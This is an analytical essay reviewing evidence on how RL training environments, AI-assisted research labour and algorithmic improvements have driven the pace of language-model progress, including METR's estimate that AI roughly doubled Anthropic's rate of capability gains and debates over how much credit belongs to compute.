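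About 15 points of the 22-point gain came between GPT-4o and o1, and the other six or seven came between o1 and o3. This only roughly separates the effect of the new idea from the effect of scaling it, because o1 already used a lot of RL compute and o3 may have had improvements besides scale.

The comparison is strong evidence that capability depends on more than pretraining, but weaker evidence about environments. Reasoning training, as Epoch AI describes it, typically combines RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, and lets the model think for longer before it answers. The 22-point gain could come from better environments, more training on the same ones, better algorithms or longer thinking, and the two numbers aren't enough to separate these effects.

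Pretraining mattered too. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and beat it by 10 points. Raschka seems about right that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model use it. An environment can reward a correct solution only if the model already knows enough to produce one occasionally.

### Who makes environments and what they cost

Sutskever's remark about dedicated teams suggests that labs build many environments themselves. They also buy them from specialist companies. General Reasoning runs a shared platform, OpenReward, which offered more than 350 environments in 2026. Taylor and Taylor say that both frontier labs and newer labs use it. Nous Research, which develops open models, has released the environments it used to train its Hermes 4 model, including one based on the board game Diplomacy. The number of environments is a poor measure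 of supply because one environment may contain a single task or thousands of variations on it.

Labs rarely disclose what they pay for training environments, but in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated what they could afford. He estimated that 5% of a large lab's budget could easily come to $1 billion, enough for 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Spending $100 on an environment would pay for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time.

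His other estimate was based on the cost of the compute used to train on each task. He guessed that an attempt at a hard software task cost between 10 cents and $1, and that a lab would make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A lab could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the task. Mechanize, a company that makes environments, had assumed much longer attempts costing about $7.50 each. With 64 attempts per training run and five runs, the compute for one task would cost $2,400. A lab that trained on a badly made $100 task would therefore waste far more on compute than it had saved on construction. Greenblatt thought Mechanize's figures were too high for the average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but agreed that compute costs were a reason to spend more on building tasks.

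AI can reduce the cost of building training environments. For coding tasks, a model can take a working open-source program, insert a bug, confirm that an existing test now fails, and write a description of the bug for another model to fix. The original code shows that the bug can be fixed, and the test checks the fix. This method works less well for tasks without tests. World models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes from a description, might produce game-like environments cheaply, but someone would still have to define success and detect it reliably.

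Greenblatt expected AI to help substantially with building training environments well before it could build them alone. He guessed that designing a good new class of environment took human engineers a few days, and that AI might do it mostly by itself in about three years, around 2028. The help was therefore likely to arrive gradually. Its effects could still compound, because better environments produce better models, which can build better environments.

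### Would better environments cause a sudden jump?

The argument for a jump is that labs scaled up RL compute before they had enough good tasks to use it on. If models could already learn much more but were held back by poor environments, better environments would improve them suddenly. A reader who replied to Greenblatt gave the example of using a computer by sight, which models did badly in 2025. The reader expected a leap instead of slow improvement if someone turned 150,000 video games into environments, each with a simple check on whether the model had won.

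Reasoning models have already made a leap on one particular kind of task. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of abstract puzzles, noted that scores had risen from 0 to 5 per cent in the four years up to GPT-4o. An early version of o3 then reached 75.7 per cent, which Chollet called a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its developers had trained it on the test's public practice puzzles, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

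Greenblatt replied that improving environments were already part of the trend. He thought better environments had produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would continue the trend instead of breaking it. In his view, a smooth curve of progress is the sum of many hard-won advances, without which it would have flattened, and several of these advances look revolutionary to the people working on them.

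Greenblatt also considered the possibility that labs had neglected environments until recently. In that case they would have to move people and money from other work that was nearly as productive, so the net gain would be modest. This assumes that labs had been spending their effort fairly sensibly. Another reader objected that labs are short of people and of ways to test ideas, so they could leave a large opportunity unused for some time. Greenblatt accepted that environments might turn out to be a much better investment than everything else, but he saw no public evidence for it. He also didn't rule out a breakthrough in making them.

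The results of 2026 do not fully support either side. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, estimates how much open-weight models (those anyone can download) improve when pretraining quality stays the same. It fits the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their pretraining loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.

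Environments can account for only part of that 6.9, which also includes the effects of better RL algorithms, more RL compute and any training on the outputs of stronger models. The formula assumes steady improvement, and it explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Greenblatt would expect this fit, but the data cover 19 models from several developers, so a jump at any one developer could go unnoticed. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the closed frontier models.

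According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from stages after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. RL environments don't directly affect pretraining loss, so they can't fully explain OpenAI's progress in 2026 unless stronger models trained in them also sped up pretraining research.

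A more ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greenblatt considered something similar in 2025, but doubted that repairing botched training runs would matter much, because even a fourfold gain in effective compute was worth only about half a year of progress. If gw is right, Greenblatt may have been right about environments but underestimated how much progress a lab can make at once after solving a single problem that had held it back.

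Anthropic's record better supports the case for a jump. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that both labs were benefiting from large-scale RL for reasoning, at different times. That would make RL a source of lasting acceleration, which is more than Greenblatt expected from better environments, but it would not show that the environments caused it. A lab could test this by training the same base model twice with the same amount of RL compute, once on its 2025 environments and once on its 2026 ones.

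## AI systems as research labour

Labs now use their own models to help develop the next ones, creating a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). A better model does more of the research or does it faster, which leads to better methods for training the next model. Switching to a better model improves every copy the lab runs at once, whereas hiring a researcher adds only one person's labour.

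The loop can speed up progress for a while and then fade. If each gain makes the next one harder to find, each new model has to add enough labour to offset the extra difficulty. The lab also needs chips to test what the model proposes, and people still do some of the work at human speed.

### Coding, experiments and ideas

AI has gone furthest in writing code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

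Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast. A project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its old time, so the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many. For a tenfold speed-up, the work that people still do at the old speed must have taken less than a tenth of their time before. Researchers can partly get around this limit by doing more of the work that has become faster, such as testing ten versions of an idea instead of one.

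Agents' coding ability is also uneven. OpenAI called its November 2026 measurements "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

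Agents now do a lot of the work of running experiments too. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, although OpenAI's compute had also grown.

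These figures are a better measure of how much labour agents supply than of how much that labour is worth. An agent may spend hours on something a person would have abandoned, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The declining demand for human help at OpenAI is better evidence that agents are useful. Several teams there had held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

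METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot experiment that comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic, so better researchers couldn't choose the better model. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the experiment covered only one short task with a clear numerical goal, and because it compared two models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

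Evidence on AI systems choosing research ideas is the most limited, but it matters most for conceptual breakthroughs. OpenAI classified its agents' written output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. This fraction is a poor measure of the agents' influence, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

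METR's pilot can't fill this gap, because everyone in it worked on a problem METR had chosen. Someone who proposes replacing recurrence with attention first has to decide that the recurrent network is the problem, and a test that supplies the problem can't show whether AI would make that decision.

In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. In one week in July, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute. If the two figures cover similar work, Claude was leading projects that needed less compute than average. Neither figure measures the value of the results, and a quarter of the work could easily produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

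### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole loop comes from METR, which placed a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

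METR measured the capability of Anthropic's models with the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the wider comparison. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

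The result depends heavily on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could also fit a one-time jump in capability with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks recent internal models rule that out. The finding also surprised some informed people, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

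METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI's contribution to the acceleration comes through people working with it.

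Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

Bot Mutiny adds details that affect how far to trust METR's assessment. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated the result, and the benchmark estimate at least comes with an interval and a range of alternatives. The claim that the acceleration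 is due to AI deserves much less confidence than the claim that it happened.

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

To double the pace of capability progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their labour is only one of several inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

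The calculation starts from effective compute. Because training compute and the efficiency of methods multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose better methods used to supply a fraction s of the total growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, progress in methods has to speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/s

If methods supplied half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Greenblatt's rough split from 2025, in which algorithms supplied two fifths of progress, would give a factor of 3.5.

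Finding better methods takes labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

This step depends on how well labour can replace compute. If substitution is easy (σ = 2 in the production function), the range falls from 4–9 to about 3.3–6.1. If it is difficult (σ = 0.5), even unlimited labour could at most double the research input, so AI labour alone could not have made methods improve three times as fast. If METR is right about the acceleration, either labour replaces compute fairly well or Anthropic also gained experiment compute.

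The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy gains sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The boost from AI therefore has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labour speed-up is a factor of about 10.

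That guess is uncertain, and Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10. For example, suppose better methods have already raised efficiency a third above the old trend, and the returns parameter r is 1. Each further gain then takes a third more research input. With labour at half the weight, that requires 1.33², or about 1.8, times as much labour. This raises the range from 4–9 to roughly 7–16. If efficiency were twice the old trend, the range would be 16–36.

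A tenfold labour speed-up also differs from having ten times the staff, because a larger staff duplicates some work, spends time coordinating, and can't start some steps until others are finished. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated 10-fold. But the match means little, because the calculation could have produced anything from 3 to 36 and so would have fitted many survey answers. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People notice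 the hours an agent saves on code more easily than the hours they lose waiting for chips.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Karthik Tadepalli objects to METR's 80 per cent because a lab with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

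Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. If compute doesn't change, progress speeds up by K^0.55. If the lab also gives its researchers K times the compute, progress speeds up by K. On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55 per cent of the joint gain and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to the 80 per cent that METR credited to AI gives

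- AI: 0.55 × 80 = 44 per cent of the acceleration
- experiment compute: 0.45 × 80 = 36 per cent

and leaves the other 20 per cent to whatever else METR had in mind.

The split depends on the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. A lab should keep adding compute until another chip costs as much as the progress it adds is worth. In this formula, the progress from one more chip is proportional to total progress divided by total compute. When labour and compute both rise K-fold, so does progress, and the ratio stays the same. If the price of compute is constant and each unit of progress is worth as much as before, the lab should therefore scale compute in proportion to labour.

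The price probably isn't constant. Extra chips have to come from a tight market, or from training runs and paying customers. If a 1 per cent rise in research compute raises the cost of the next unit by ε per cent, the lab buys less, and AI's share of the joint gain becomes

(0.55 + ε) / (1 + ε)

| How the cost of extra compute behaves | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
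|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.5-fold with each doubling of compute | 72% | 57% |
| Rises 2.5-fold with each doubling | 81% | 64% |
| The lab can't get any more at all | 100% | 80% |

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, Tadepalli concedes that costs are probably not constant. He still thinks AI's share is well below METR's figure, because costs would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI to account for even 80 per cent of the joint gain. Slow adjustment could also raise AI's share, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and he would be "shocked" if a frontier lab managed its compute so badly.

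An episode at OpenAI supports his point about speed. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to the analysed RL workloads for models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. OpenAI's other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A lab can evidently move compute between research projects within days, although taking it away from customers is harder.

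The interviews also suggest that compute matters. Barlark reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". When agents write the code, a researcher can test many more ideas, and each test needs chips. It also isn't obvious from the exponents that AI caused most of the acceleration. If the compute exponent is about 0.59, as Anthropic's 2025 spending implies, and the price is constant, AI's share would be only 33 per cent.

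Tadepalli's account is hard to reconcile with a tenfold labour speed-up. If labour and experiment compute had both risen tenfold above their old trends, software progress would be ten times as fast, and nobody has measured a speed-up close to that. If compute grows in step with labour, methods can improve two or three times as fast with only two or three times the labour. So either the staff reports of 12 are far too high, or experiment compute has fallen well behind labour. Internal figures for experiment compute could settle this, but they are not public.

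METR and Tadepalli can both be right, because they may be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the extra compute, so removing AI would remove both parts of the gain, and METR may have counted it that way. A limit on research compute would leave the AI in place and remove only the gain from the extra compute, so Tadepalli's split is the relevant one for anyone considering such a limit.

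The distinction affects Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. On Tadepalli's numbers, AI alone would have raised the pace by only about 44 per cent. On a separate question, METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

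### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that this feedback will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simple version of the loop, an improvement of one unit leads to research that adds f units, which leads to research that adds f², and so on. If f is below 1, the total is

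1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

On this reading, Naam puts f between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback then eventually makes each outside improvement 11 to 25 per cent larger, and growth still depends on people and chips. If f were 1, the gains would continue indefinitely.

Naam argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which models excel, and that impressive figures for AI use correspond to much smaller gains in progress. He also thinks that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. OpenAI's figures partly fit this view. Within months, its agents went from doing less labour than its people to doing three times as much, but the company expects progress to grow more slowly than agent use.

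Naam also claims that there are no signs of acceleration. The best reply is METR's assessment, published six weeks later, in which METR found such signs at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, replied differently in his introduction. He is agnostic about an explosion, but thinks it may matter little in practice, because AI is improving so quickly that it will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects anyway.

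Naam's main claim could still hold even with a doubled pace, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add less with each generation. Cotra and Naam both think AI has to keep improving just to hold the current pace. Cotra expects by default that it will, and that the speed-ups will compound, an expectation that has led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Naam expects the added difficulty of research to outweigh AI's improvements. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

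METR's pilot allows a rough comparison of the two forces. On one task, Fable 5 made researchers 1.8 times as productive as Opus 4.6 did. If a new generation of models had the same effect across a lab, the result would depend on experiment compute. With r equal to 1, labour given half the weight and experiment compute on trend, the extra labour would offset the added difficulty of a 34 per cent gain in software efficiency, since √1.8 is 1.34. A generation of models probably requires a larger gain than that, which supports Naam's argument. If the lab increased experiment compute in proportion to labour, the extra research would offset the added difficulty of an 80 per cent gain. The task was an eight-hour contest to speed up a script and didn't include choosing research problems, so the productivity gain for a whole lab could be much larger or smaller than 1.8 times.

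## Which ideas produced the past efficiency gains

The calculations about AI labour use a single figure for software efficiency, so they can't show which ideas raised it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes find one worth about 2, and occasionally find one worth about 10. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 multiply to slightly more than 10, so the same total gain could come from many small ideas or one large one. If small improvements produced most past progress, a growing research effort should keep producing gains at a fairly predictable rate. Forecasting is harder if most of it came from two or three large ideas, because there are so few past cases to learn from.

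### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare ideas by their compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance

Suppose an old design needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a pretraining loss of 3.0, and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰. The efficiency gain is a factor of 3. If the gain stays the same at larger scales, a lab that switches designs and still uses 6 × 10²⁰ operations gets a model that the old design would have needed 18 × 10²⁰ operations to match. Much of the dispute about past progress is over whether gains do stay the same as compute grows.

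Developers use the same measure to decide what goes into a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change to pretraining on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The developers fit a curve to the losses of the unchanged design and use it to work out how much compute that design would need to match the loss of the changed one. They keep a change only if it saves compute reliably across sizes and doesn't harm stability or later test scores.

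### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of total progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published figures for size, training data and performance on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which models and data become more effective every year:

loss = a / (N × e^(gₙt))^p + b / (D × e^(g_d t))^q

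N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the date. As methods improve, a model or dataset of fixed size can do the work of a larger one. Its effective size grows at rate gₙ for models and g_d for datasets. Since compute is proportional to N × D, better methods alone make effective compute grow at rate gₙ + g_d.

By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues calculated that this amounts to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Later work often quotes the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023 instead.

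The researchers called the extrapolation naive, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their formula also assumes that efficiency rises smoothly over time, so its smooth result is not evidence that ideas arrived smoothly. When they added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated that it improved efficiency 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

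In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) points out a more basic problem, which is that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If labs with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress in methods, but if those labs use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates that progress.

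Whitfill gives evidence that the estimate is too high because Ho and colleagues' fit understates q, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grows. The fit gives a q of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The fit divides each year's improvement by q to convert it into an equivalent amount of data, so a q that is nine times too small makes the estimated yearly rate of progress about nine times too high.

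The factor of nine applies to the rate of improvement, so dividing by it would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is hard to believe, since nearly every estimate credits the transformer alone with more than a threefold gain. Whitfill presents the factor as a first pass, derives it only for data, and notes that the two values of q could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

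### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative (a test called an ablation), and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

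| Modern choice | Replaced with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

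Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM to an early transformer, gives a predicted efficiency for the modern design of 21.7 times that of an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The mismatch was similar among transformers, where undoing four improvements together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, while multiplying their separately measured effects gives 3.55.

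An old component tested inside a new design looks worse than it did in the designs of its time, so a list of published improvements overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

Even with generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), the total gain at this small scale was about 76-fold. The earlier estimate was about 290 times larger.

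### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes. After subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted these curves, where C is training compute:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two loss formulas equal shows that this ratio is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power (0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 0.39, so it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute.

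An idea with this property is called scale-dependent. The refinements since 2017 were not very scale-dependent. A transformer without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

The other scale-dependent idea corrected how labs divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a DeepMind team, testing a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The two rules give nearly the same results at the sizes Kaplan's team had studied but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the second rule raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 ×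 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. They calculated this from published scaling laws, assuming that developers followed each rule in turn.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
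| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and other refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

Two ideas therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenisers, many small innovations they didn't test, or error in their own curves could explain the difference.

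### Steady progress without steady discovery

When an innovation helps more at larger scale, measured efficiency can keep rising without new ideas. Steven Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then made them bigger every year until 2025, with no other change. Their measured efficiency relative to LSTMs would have risen throughout, even though nobody had discovered anything after 2018.

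The measured rate also depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows about fourfold a year. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency rises about 63 per cent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the measured pace in image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult performance target.

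This affects the returns parameter, r, because estimates of r attribute growth in efficiency to research. If some of that growth came from running an old idea at a larger scale, research produced less than the estimates imply. Ho concludes that existing models could greatly overstate the importance of research effort. But he also thinks efficiency has recently risen about tenfold a year (plausibly between 2 and 50 times), which is faster than most estimates of r assume and would raise r.

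Small developers have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

Growing compute can make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now outperform an LSTM by about 100-fold, so somebody would almost certainly notice. If so, more compute helps discovery both by allowing more experiments and by making good ideas easier to notice.

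### How firm is the 88 per cent?

The transformer's 352-fold gain is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two main ideas still supplied most of it, so the ranking of the ideas is much more certain than the total.

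In the experiments, a single-layer LSTM built to a 2017 recipe represents every design before the transformer. A two-layer version did worse, which is some reassurance that using one layer didn't put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid the transformer's advantage late in a passage.

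A 2023-sized LSTM is also an unrealistic baseline, since hardly anyone would have kept scaling that design unchanged. Researchers would have looked for something better, and state-space models eventually came close to transformers. The factor of 352 compares LSTMs with transformers, and it may greatly overstate how much progress would have been lost without the 2017 paper.

Other estimates of the transformer's gain differ widely. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculated it from the original translation results. Their low estimate is the smaller transformer's 23-fold reduction in compute. Their high estimate comes from the larger transformer, which roughly matched a group of networks that had used about 50 times as much compute.

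| Estimate | Method | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to 231 models | 7.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results from 2017 | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small runs extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small runs extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352 |

Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments at two small model sizes. Three improvements they expected to help at any scale gave a combined efficiency gain of up to 3.5 times. The scale-dependent ideas made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but the runs were too small to show the large gains the theory predicts.

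Mixture-of-experts may also be a scale-dependent idea. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. If either study is right, mixture-of-experts would be a third large idea, and the comparison with ordinary transformers would show some growth instead of none.

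### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of datasets, which the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge argues account for most of the progress in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the later model Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 can probably recall more from old, obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure that.

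Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, and separate effects for recipe and data explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

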